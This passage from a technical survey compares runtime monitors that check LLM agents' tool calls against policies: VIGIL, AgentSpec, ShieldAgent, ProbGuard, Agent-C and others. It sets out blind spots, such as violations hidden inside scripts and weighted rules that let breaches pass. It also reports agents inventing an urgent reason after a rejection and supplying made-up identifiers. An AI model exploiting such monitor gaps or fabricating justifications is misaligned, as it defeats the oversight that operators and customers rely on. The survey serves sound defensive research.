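*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an SMT solver to check the order of actions as well as values. Its monitor enforces the written instructions of *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that people can add to an agent. The monitor first converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status and part of the output. This way, a rule about reading a file applies whether the agent used a file tool or a shell command.

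VIGIL has six ready-made rule forms:

- Something never happens.
- One event requires an earlier one.
- One event requires a later one.
- One event requires another within a set number of steps.
- A problem is resolved by the end of the run.
- Something stays forbidden from one event until another.

A shared variable can tie two events to the same value. In slightly simplified notation, the flown-flight rule is:

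precedence(cancel with reservation = x, unflown check with reservation = x)

Because a trace is finite, VIGIL can expand this rule into one condition per event. In the trace where the agent checks RES456 and then cancels RES123, the second event's condition is that if it cancels a reservation, an earlier event must have checked that reservation. The only earlier event checked RES456, so the solver reports that the recorded facts and the rule can't both be true. Its unsatisfiable core contains only the second event's condition, which identifies the cancellation as the call to block. VIGIL runs one such query for each rule.

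This query has the lenient form, since it asks whether the facts are consistent with the policy. But VIGIL, like FORGE's Datalog rules, treats whatever the trace doesn't record as false. This leaves no unknown facts, so the strict and lenient queries give the same answer. A missing confirmation therefore leads to a block, but VIGIL doesn't detect a forbidden action that the trace fails to record.

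In Li and colleagues' example of such a gap, a skill required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that did both, so the trace contained only one event, "run this script", and VIGIL didn't detect the violation. Recording what happens inside scripts would close this gap, but it requires deeper monitoring of the computer the agent runs on.

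The main test used 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a skill's instructions.

| Method | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which checks permissions for each call | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which applies trigger-based rules | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL found the most violations, while the judge raised fewer false alarms. The selection of runs probably helped VIGIL, because Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace. On AgentDojo, where a single call often reveals the violation, VIGIL's advantage over the judge disappeared. The *F1 score*, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 94.2% for VIGIL and 94.1% for the judge.

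When Li and colleagues gave VIGIL the actions without their arguments, it caught 63.9% of violations instead of 95.8%. Most of the additional misses involved a particular path, target or object, like the difference between RES123 and RES456.

The researchers also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills and confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. In one run, the instructions for a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if the Databricks command-line program was out of date. The version check didn't return the required result, but the agent ran the commands anyway. This study replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the commands, so it shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked but not how agents would have responded.

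VIGIL takes 4.38 seconds per trace on average, but the solver's check takes only 0.27 seconds. Most of the remaining time is spent on Claude Opus 4.6 translating the skill's instructions into rules. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translation for reuse. A person could then also review it, which could prevent some false alarms. In one case, the instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL wrongly flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

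### Rules with triggers and conditions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a simpler language. A rule consists of a trigger, which is an event such as a proposed action, a list of conditions and a response. If the trigger occurs and all the conditions are true, the monitor carries out the response. The airline rule could look like this:

```
rule @flown_check_before_cancel
trigger CancelReservation
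check !same_reservation_checked
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule is easy to read, but it has no operators for order in time. A developer has to write the condition as a Python function that searches the trace for a check of the same reservation, and the rule works correctly only if that function does. This is also relevant to AgentSpec's low score in the VIGIL study, because Li and colleagues deliberately didn't add a memory of the trace when they adapted AgentSpec to the test.

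Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agents. For coding agents, they used 25 kinds of risky instruction with 30 cases each. The published counts add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the agent's 58 programs did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those programs, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. The rules were weakest on side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through effects such as timing, and flagged 3 of 25 such programs.

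In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the cars obeyed the traffic rules in every run. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so these results provide little evidence about unforeseen hazards. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of o1's household rules banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

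The three approaches compare as follows. Their authors used different computers and tasks, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Approach | What the rules can express | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: triggers and conditions | Any condition a developer can program, but order and matching identifiers need custom code | About 1 to 3 ms to evaluate the conditions |
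| Xiao and colleagues: temporal contracts | Order, counts, limits and later obligations, with separate assumptions about the surroundings | About 0.1 to 0.2 ms per call |
| Li and colleagues: solver queries over the trace | Order, deadlines in steps, and identifiers that must match across calls | 0.27 s per trace, plus about 4 s if a language model has to translate the policy |

Speed should rarely decide which method to use, and the ability to match identifiers will usually matter more. Wang and colleagues' coding agents took 25.4 seconds per run on average, so even an extra quarter of a second adds little. Rule sets for current benchmarks are also small. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for the 43 tools in three τ²-bench domains, and He and colleagues, who combine a monitor with a check of the whole plan, needed 24 formulas for the airline domain.

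### What a monitor can't enforce

Some policies can't be enforced this way, however good the rules and facts are. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that if a monitor can only watch a run and halt it, it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Xiao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both build on this result.

The monitor has to decide whether to halt a run based only on the events so far. Halting rules out every way the run could have continued. Halting is therefore justified only if all those continuations would break the policy, and only safety properties guarantee that every violation reaches a point where this is true.

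The rule about confirmation emails is a liveness property, so it fails this test. If the monitor halts the run after the cancellation, the monitor itself causes the violation, because the customer never gets the email. If it lets the run continue, the agent may still never send the email.

A deadline can turn part of such a requirement into a safety property. For example, "The agent must send the email as its next action" is violated if the next action is anything else. Xiao and colleagues' monitor handles rules of this kind by prompting the agent to make the required call and rejecting any other, but the agent can still end the session without making it. For requirements with no deadline, the monitor lists any that are unmet at the end of the session and prompts the agent to fulfill them.

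Most monitors for agents drop one call and let the agent continue, rather than halting it. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a more general kind of monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress actions and insert new ones, so it can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. The airline's monitor could hold back a cancellation until the agent also proposes the confirmation email, and then run both. If the agent never proposes the email, the booking stays in place and the rule still holds. Holding back a call works only if the agent doesn't need its result in the meantime, for example to state the refund amount in the email.

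The monitor could also send a standard email itself after each cancellation. Inserting actions this way suits steps with fixed content that the company controls, but the monitor can't give consent on a customer's behalf.

An AgentSpec rule can end the run, ask the user, ask the language model to reconsider or carry out a prepared action. A prepared action matters most when stopping is dangerous. In Wang and colleagues' driving tests, a handwritten rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking when another vehicle was within 10 meters, which let the car slow down smoothly. The rule that o1 wrote for the same purpose made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within 5 meters. A prepared action can also break another rule, so Wang and colleagues' monitor checks the rules again after each intervention.

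## Weighing rules when they or the facts are uncertain

A monitor that blocks a call whenever any rule flags it wrongly blocks more compliant calls as the rule set grows. Suppose 20 rules apply to a call and each wrongly flags 1% of compliant calls. If the errors are independent, a compliant call passes all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the monitor wrongly blocks about 18% of compliant calls. With 50 such rules, it would wrongly block about 40%.

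Some researchers give each rule a weight, so that an action can break a minor rule and still go ahead. Others estimate how likely the agent is to break a rule later in the run. Both methods produce a number, and the team has to choose a threshold for it. Using a threshold can reduce the number of actions stopped by mistake, but it also weakens what the check guarantees.

### Weighted rules for moderating text

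*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) uses weighted rules to detect unsafe text going into or out of a language model. Classifiers first estimate the probability that a text belongs to each of several categories, such as self-harm, and that it is unsafe overall. Rules then connect the categories. For example, an intention to self-harm implies self-harm, and self-harm implies that the text is unsafe.

The rules form a *Markov logic network*, a model that assigns a probability to every *possible world*, or combination of true and false statements. A world's score is the probability that the classifiers give it, multiplied by e raised to the total weight of the rules that hold in it. The probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the worlds in which it is unsafe, divided by the total score of all worlds.

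In one example, a passage describes a woman who wants to hurt herself to numb emotional pain. The category scores shown range from 0.32 to 0.45, and the classifier for unsafe text gives 0.48. Although each score is below 0.5, combining them with the rules raises the probability that the passage is unsafe to 0.63. Because n statements produce 2ⁿ worlds, Kang and Li also built a faster version that processes related categories in groups, which gives 0.65 for the same passage.

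### How ShieldAgent reaches a verdict

ShieldAgent, whose developers include both Kang and Li, applies weighted rules to an agent's actions. It works in six steps, the first three of them before deployment:

1. **Extraction.** GPT-4o splits the policy documents into single requirements, records the scope and source of each, and translates them into temporal logic.
2. **Refinement and pruning.** GPT-4o rewrites rules that are inaccurate, too vague to check or made up of several requirements. To find vague rules, the system measures how similar each predicate is to the others, since a predicate that resembles many others is probably too general. GPT-4o then merges duplicates. The two stages alternate until nothing changes or the budget runs out, and experts may review the result.
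3. **Grouping by action.** The system clusters rules with related predicates and attaches the relevant clusters to each action. A proposed deletion then triggers the rules about deleting data but not those about buying products.
4. **Truth values.** When the agent proposes an action, a language model plans how to establish each predicate. It can search earlier steps, put a yes-or-no question to a small model trained for this purpose, or send text, images or audio to a moderation service.
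5. **Formal check.** ShieldAgent generates code that evaluates each rule with these truth values, and it lists the rules that the action would break.
6. **Weighted verdict.** It combines the rules' weights and labels the action safe or unsafe.

Grouping reduces false stops even without weights. If only 5 of the 20 rules in the opening example apply to cancellations, the monitor wrongly stops about 5% of compliant cancellations instead of 18%.

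#### Comparing two worlds

For the verdict, ShieldAgent fixes the truth values of all the facts and compares the world in which the agent acts with the world in which it doesn't. In slightly simplified notation, Chen and colleagues define the probability of acting as:

P(act) = (1/Z) × exp(total weight of the rules that hold if the agent acts)

P(not act) has the same form, and Z scales the results so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The action counts as safe if:

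P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε

The threshold ε sets the monitor's tolerance. Suppose the airline has one rule, "if the customer has flown, don't cancel", and the customer has flown. A world where the agent cancels breaks the rule and scores e⁰ = 1, while a world where it doesn't cancel satisfies the rule and scores e raised to the rule's weight.

| Weight of the broken rule | Score if the agent acts | Score if it doesn't | P(act) | P(not act) | Difference | Verdict with ε = −0.1 |
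|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 | Unsafe |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.475 | 0.525 | −0.05 | **Safe** |

In the second row, the action passes even though it breaks the rule. At this threshold, an action can break prohibitions with a total weight of up to about 0.2, so it could break two rules of weight 0.1 but not three.

With ε = 0, any broken prohibition with a positive weight makes the action unsafe if no other rule favors the action. If all the rules are prohibitions, not acting satisfies them all, so the difference can never be above zero and a positive ε would block every action.

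Weights can also make a translation error more harmful. Chen and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o contain an example of the reversed implication discussed earlier, translating "only authorized users can access personal data" into a formula in which authorization and a legitimate need imply access. With hard rules, such a formula fails to block unauthorized access, and with weights it can also override a correct rule. Suppose the airline's limit on a booking's age is mistranslated as "if the booking is at most 24 hours old, cancel it", with a weight of 3. For a 12-hour-old booking whose customer has already flown, the reversed rule outweighs the prohibition, which has a weight of 2. The difference is +0.46, so the cancellation passes.

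#### Where the weights come from

Chen and colleagues learn the weights from real or simulated actions labelled safe or unsafe. They reason that some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and that treating every rule as absolute would cause too many false alarms. Training penalizes a negative difference for a safe action and a positive difference for an unsafe one.

An unsafe action that breaks a prohibition with a positive weight already has a negative difference, so it adds no penalty, however small the weight. A safe action that appears to break the rule does add a penalty, and training lowers the weight. A rule that never flags a safe example keeps its random starting weight. The weights of these rules therefore depend on how often the rules wrongly flagged safe actions, and are a poor guide to how harmful a violation would be.

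#### Uncertain facts

ShieldAgent's weights account for uncertainty about the rules but not about the facts, because ShieldAgent sets each predicate to true or false before it weighs the rules. Kang and Li's R2-Guard keeps the classifiers' probabilities in the final calculation. Suppose a model gives a 49% probability that the customer has flown. A yes-or-no check would record "not flown", the difference would be 0, and the cancellation would pass. If the calculation used the 49%, as in R2-Guard, the rule of weight 2 would give a difference of −0.27, and the monitor would stop the cancellation at ε = −0.1.

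ShieldAgent includes rules about how facts relate to each other, for example that private data belongs to GitLab's "red data" class. Chen and colleagues expect these rules to make the verdict more robust to wrong truth values. But once the facts are fixed, such a rule has the same truth value in both worlds, so it can't change which world is more probable.

#### What "verified" means here

ShieldAgent judges an action "safe" when code evaluates the relevant rules, using truth values that came largely from language models, and the weighted result meets the threshold. An action can therefore break a rule and still be judged safe. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so an agent could break the rule of weight 0.1 fifty times in a run and pass every time.

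### GuardAgent and the measured results

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model to check another agent's actions, but it doesn't weight the rules. The model turns written safety requests into a step-by-step plan and then into code, using similar past cases as examples. If the code finds a violation, GuardAgent denies the action and gives the reason. For instance, when an administrator asks a hospital agent for a patient's lab results, the code compares the databases the agent needs with those the administrator may use, and finds that the administrator may not use the lab database.

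Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on two datasets they built. One has 316 questions from physicians, nurses and administrators about intensive-care records. The other has 200 web tasks with six rules, such as no car rental without a driver's license and no hotel booking for anyone under 18. GuardAgent's accuracy was above 98% on the medical questions and above 83% on the web tasks. The medical questions may be easier because the code mostly compares two lists, whereas for the web rules the model first has to classify the task, for example as renting a car or not. In both cases the model writes the code during the check, so each check can introduce a new translation error.

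Chen and colleagues compared ShieldAgent with GuardAgent and the two ways of prompting GPT-4o described earlier. The table averages their results for the two kinds of attack. *Rule recall* is the share of broken rules that the guard correctly names.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Rule recall | GPT-4o queries per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 s |
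| Rule by rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 s |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 s |

Rule-by-rule prompting wrongly flags more than twice as many safe runs as direct prompting does, which illustrates the problem described at the start of this section. ShieldAgent avoids most of these false alarms, but the comparison doesn't show how much its rule weights contribute, because ShieldAgent also uses refined rules, grouping, tools and specially trained models.

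The paper gives two figures for the overall improvement in accuracy, 11.3% in the abstract and 10.2% in the results section. The first is the relative gain over rule-by-rule prompting, which averages 81.8, compared with 91.05 for ShieldAgent before rounding. The second doesn't follow from the published averages. ShieldAgent leads GuardAgent, the strongest of the other methods on average, by about 8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also report that ShieldAgent uses 64.7% fewer queries and 58.2% less time than rule-by-rule prompting. The query count leaves out ShieldAgent's own small models, and direct prompting is still five times faster than ShieldAgent.

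ShieldAgent also did best on three existing benchmarks, with 91.1% accuracy on ST-WebAgentBench, 94.1% on a set of attacks on web agents, and 86.9% on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks. The numbers in the detailed AgentHarm results have been "slightly perturbed" by 0.1, according to the caption, which gives no reason. The change is small, but researchers shouldn't deliberately alter the measurements they publish.

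Since half of the test runs are safe, ShieldAgent's accuracy and false positive rate imply that it misses about 13% of unsafe runs. If one run in 100 were unsafe, as might be the case in ordinary use, only about one in six or seven of the runs it flagged would actually be unsafe.

#### Compliance in live runs

Chen and colleagues also had each guard check a web agent's actions step by step and give the agent feedback. The table shows the share of *successful* tasks in which the agent followed the policy.

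| Environment | No guard | Rule by rule | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 46.8% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Reddit forum | 45.9% | 55.4% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 32.0% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 75.1% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| SuiteCRM | 36.0% | 41.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |

ShieldAgent improved compliance everywhere and more than doubled it on GitLab, but the agent still broke the policy in about half of its successful GitLab tasks. Either ShieldAgent missed many of these violations or the agent didn't follow its feedback. The figures also leave out failed tasks, so compliance would rise if a guard made the agent fail at tasks where it tended to break rules, even if the agent completed no more tasks safely.

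### Predicting violations from earlier runs

ShieldAgent assesses the action the agent is about to take. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) call such guards reactive, because it may be too late to prevent a violation once it is imminent. For example, a car may no longer be able to brake in time to avoid a collision. Their system, ProbGuard, estimates whether a violation is likely later in the run.

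ProbGuard learns a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a combination of predicates, such as "the stove is on and the agent is out of the kitchen". ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In an example from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, the agent made 184 moves from the state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, and it turned on the stove in 31 of them, or 16.85%. ProbGuard also gives a small probability to moves that are possible but never occurred in the recorded runs.

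Suppose a household agent must not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes, and the learned chain has these (invented) probabilities:

- In the kitchen with the stove on, the agent turns it off with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2.
- Outside the kitchen with the stove on, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3.

Let k be the probability of an eventual violation when the agent is in the kitchen, and a the probability when it is outside. Then k = 0.2a and a = 0.3 + 0.7k, which gives k ≈ 0.07 and a ≈ 0.35. The probability of remaining safe is therefore about 93% in the kitchen and falls to about 65% when the agent leaves. A monitor with a threshold of 90% intervenes as soon as the agent leaves, while one with a threshold of 50% doesn't intervene before the violation.

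#### The guarantee

ProbGuard gives a *probably approximately correct* guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the learned chain's estimate of the probability of staying safe has at least a 95% chance of being within 10 percentage points of the true value. A team can choose different numbers for both. The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the estimate, so the agent may still act unsafely.

The full guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household agents, and too many to be practical for driving. For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use a weaker guarantee that needs 185 to 1,016 runs but assumes that any move missing from the recordings is impossible. Their experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the monitors they tested.

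The guarantee also assumes that the predicates capture everything relevant to the agent's next step. If an agent is more likely to skip a check after a customer complains, and no predicate records complaints, the chain will underestimate the risk after a complaint. ProbGuard doesn't update the chain during use, so a company that changes the agent's language model should record new runs.

#### Warning times and false alarms

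Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten logic and doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven simulated scenarios. The longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7, but the false positive rate on safe runs at that threshold was 100%, so this result doesn't show that ProbGuard could tell unsafe runs from safe ones. At 0.5 the false positive rate was 75%.

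At 0.3 there were no false alarms, and warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. In three of the seven scenarios they were below one second. The 0.01-second warning is too short to be useful, since computing the prediction takes about 0.1 seconds.

The second test used a simulated household with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. ProbGuard either stopped the run when the predicted safety was too low or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

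| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks. Warning the agent at 0.9 led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. However, the agent can ignore a warning, and with warnings one run in seven was still unsafe.

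Dantas and colleagues cite the reduction from 40.63% to 14.07% in their summary of runtime monitoring, which they consider the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. They say its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. They also give their lowest rating for certainty of evidence to seven of the nine main claims they assessed in this field.

### Choosing between hard and soft rules

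Hard rules suit irreversible actions whose conditions the system can check against a trusted record, such as cancelling a booking, sending a payment or deleting a file. Wrongly blocking such an action usually leads to a second lookup or a call to an employee, while wrongly approving one may leave the customer without a flight. Hard rules are also easier to audit because an auditor can see which rule led to a denial, whereas a difference of −0.12 means little without the weights and the threshold.

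If a hard rule causes many false stops, correcting the rule or its data source is usually better than giving the rule a low weight. VIGIL wrongly flagged an agent for moving one calendar appointment because the rule left out the word "bulk". A lower weight would have let the agent move the appointment, but it would also have let through the bulk changes that the instructions restricted. Adding the word fixes the error and keeps the restriction on bulk changes.

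Soft rules are more useful when the fact is a matter of degree and a mistake is easy to reverse. For example, whether a forum post is offensive may depend on several weak signals, and a moderator can restore a post that the system wrongly hid. Scores can also help a company decide which runs its staff should review first, since this needs only a rough ranking.

Prediction helps most when a monitor can't prevent the harm at the last step. A moving car needs time to brake, and a stove stays on after the agent has left. But a cancellation takes a single call, which an ordinary monitor can deny, so an early warning adds little. For agents that work through tool calls, a high predicted risk is therefore a better reason to request an extra check than to end the run.

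A company can also use both hard and weighted rules in one system. In a Markov logic network, a hard rule is one with infinite weight. ShieldAgent returns a list of broken rules along with its verdict, so a monitor could deny any irreversible call that has a broken rule listed and use the weighted verdict for all other calls. The list is only as accurate as the truth values used to produce it, so the facts for irreversible calls should come from records.

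## Handling a blocked action without losing the task

When a monitor denies a call, the agent still has to handle the customer's request. It may find a compliant way to finish, propose the same call again or give up. All three leave a record without violations, so a team also has to count the tasks the agent finishes.

### Safe success rate

The *safe success rate* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. The *unsafe success rate* is the share it completes correctly while breaking at least one. The two add up to the ordinary success rate. In most benchmarks, "correctly" means the database ends in the right state. If the customer asks for something forbidden, the right state may be an unchanged database.

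The table applies these measures to 100 tasks, with invented numbers.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor only blocks | Monitor also suggests a next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no violation | 40 | 38 | 53 |
| Correct, with a violation | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Not completed correctly | 40 | 62 | 47 |
| **Success rate** | 60% | 38% | 53% |
| **Safe success rate** | 40% | 38% | 53% |
| **Conformance** | 70% | 100% | 100% |

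Without a monitor, the agent breaks a rule in 30 tasks and fails 10 of them. The blocking monitor stops every violation. The agent then finds a compliant way to complete 4 of the 20 tasks it used to complete unsafely, and fails the other 16. The monitor also wrongly blocks compliant calls in 6 of the 40 safe tasks, and the agent fails those too, so it completes 40 − 6 + 4 = 38 tasks. The third monitor makes the same 6 mistakes, but its suggestions help the agent safely complete 14 of the 20 unsafe tasks and 5 that it used to fail.

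Stopping a real violation can't lower the safe success rate, because a task completed with a violation doesn't count towards it. That rate falls only when the monitor interferes with runs that would have complied. The ordinary success rate can fall in either case.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what happens after a block on the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. They used two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and three architectures:

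- **Tool-Calling:** the model proposes a call, and the call runs immediately.
- **Triad:** a planner suggests the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier approves or rejects it. The verifier applies general checks but doesn't have the policy.
- **Triad-Safety:** the same arrangement, with the policy's rules in the verifier's instructions.

The same model plays all three roles, so the verifier is an LLM judge, not a logical check. After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and revises the call. If the verifier rejects three attempts in one turn, the third runs anyway, which happened in only 28 runs. A separate script searched the logs for three kinds of violation: acting before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using invented data. The table shows the results of 2,970 runs.

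| Model and architecture | Airline: success | Airline: safe success | Retail: success | Retail: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Tool-Calling | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, Tool-Calling | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
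| GLM-4-9B, Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

According to the paper, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals on retail tasks. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, mainly because the models supplied invented user identifiers. The script found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

These two percentages are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same violations. Across all settings, the verifiers rejected little more than one call per run, far too few to have stopped 94% of the violations when nearly every run still contained one. The verifier's instructions probably explain the gap. It had to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so a search with an invented identifier would have passed.

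The results are also weaker evidence against blocking than they first appear. Sah and colleagues emphasize that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but the agents rarely succeeded in any case. GPT-OSS-20B's safe success rate was near zero with or without a verifier, and GLM-4-9B's rate on airline tasks rose from 0.7% without a verifier to about 5% with one. Among runs with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when there were no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% when there were only rejections, and 7.7% when there were both.

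The increase in computation is clearer. The two architectures with a verifier used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as Tool-Calling and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the *verifier tax*. Much of it comes from the planner and the verifier, so a logical monitor would avoid part of it.

Both models are small, and larger ones may recover better. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as moderate. In their survey, they consider the verifier tax the field's most consequential empirical finding, but they found no independent replication of it.

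### Five possible responses

A designer has five main options when a monitor blocks a call.

| Response | Example | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and stop | The run ends before the agent cancels RES123 | An attack is likely, or no compliant action exists | It ends tasks that one more lookup would have saved |
| Return the violated rule | "A cancellation requires a check that shows no flown flights" | A capable agent has several ways to comply | The agent repeats the call or falsely claims to meet the condition |
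| Offer a compliant alternative | The same refund, but to the original payment method | One argument is wrong and the rules determine a valid value | The alternative complies but isn't what the customer wants |
| Advise on the next step | "First check the flight status of RES123" | A required step is missing | The agent ignores the advice, or a wrong rule produces bad advice |
| Ask a person | An employee reviews the cancellation | Records and customer disagree, or the case needs an exception | Delay and staff time |

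Returning the rule can backfire if the agent can simply claim to meet the missing condition. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a travel policy that allows business class on short flights only for an urgent reason. When the booking tool rejected a request and mentioned this condition, agents without a monitor often invented an urgent reason and tried again. A monitor should therefore take the reason from the user's request, or suggest an economy booking that doesn't need one.

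The best response to a blocked action may be to refuse the request and transfer the user to staff. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer asked to cancel a basic-economy booking that he said he had made 10 hours earlier. The record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old, and he had no insurance. After the verifier rejected the cancellation, the agent explained the policy, kept to the recorded date when the customer insisted, and transferred him to an employee. This counted as a success on the benchmark.

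The agent should take particular care with an irreversible alternative. If a customer asked for business class, the monitor may suggest economy, but the agent should get the customer's agreement before buying the ticket.

### Agent-C: making the model write another call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which rejects a non-compliant tool call before it is sent and has the model write another. Its rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the tools' current data. For example, one retail rule lets the agent look up an order only after identifying the customer who owns it.

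Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and asks the solver Z3 whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. This is a lenient query, but the past events are fixed, so the unknowns are mostly future calls. If no continuation works, Agent-C proceeds in one of two ways:

- **Constrained generation** requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the completed call breaks a rule, it goes back to the tool's name and makes the rejected choice less likely.
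- **Reprompting** is for commercial models that don't expose these probabilities. Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again.

After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which the model receives at its next step. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether a required call is still missing and, if so, marks the run as ended in error.

Kamath and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on τ-bench with reprompting. What they call *utility* is the safe success rate.

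| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Safe success rose in all four comparisons, but by much less than conformance. With Agent-C, about 29 more of every 100 GPT-5 runs on airline tasks were free of violations, but only about 5 more were safe successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain on airline tasks is about as large as its margin of error.

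The 100% figures follow from Agent-C's design and don't show that the rules match the policy. The confirmation rules are a weak point because the evidence of a customer's approval comes from the agent's own call to a tool the researchers gave it for recording that approval.

The paper's abstract gives a lower average starting conformance, 83.7% for GPT-5 and 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the average includes 34 adversarial tasks in which users ask for something forbidden. The abstract also reports that utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are higher than the task-weighted averages of the published results for ordinary tasks, which rose from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5 and from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

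Weaker models gained more. With constrained generation, the safe success rate of Qwen3-32B on retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. AgentSpec's rules raised it to 37.4%, while DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance, lowered it to 9.6%. On airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C's two methods on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Constrained generation reached 42.1% safe success on retail tasks, while reprompting reached 36.5%. Reprompting also discarded 257 tokens per step, compared with 18 for constrained generation.

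### MENTOR: working out the next step

Agent-C relies on the model to find another call, while MENTOR, a system by Anand and colleagues, finds a compliant one itself. Before deployment, a language model translates the policy into temporal logic for the order of calls and SMT constraints for their arguments. A program then treats each run as a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment determines the results. Each position in the game records which requirements the agent still has to meet.

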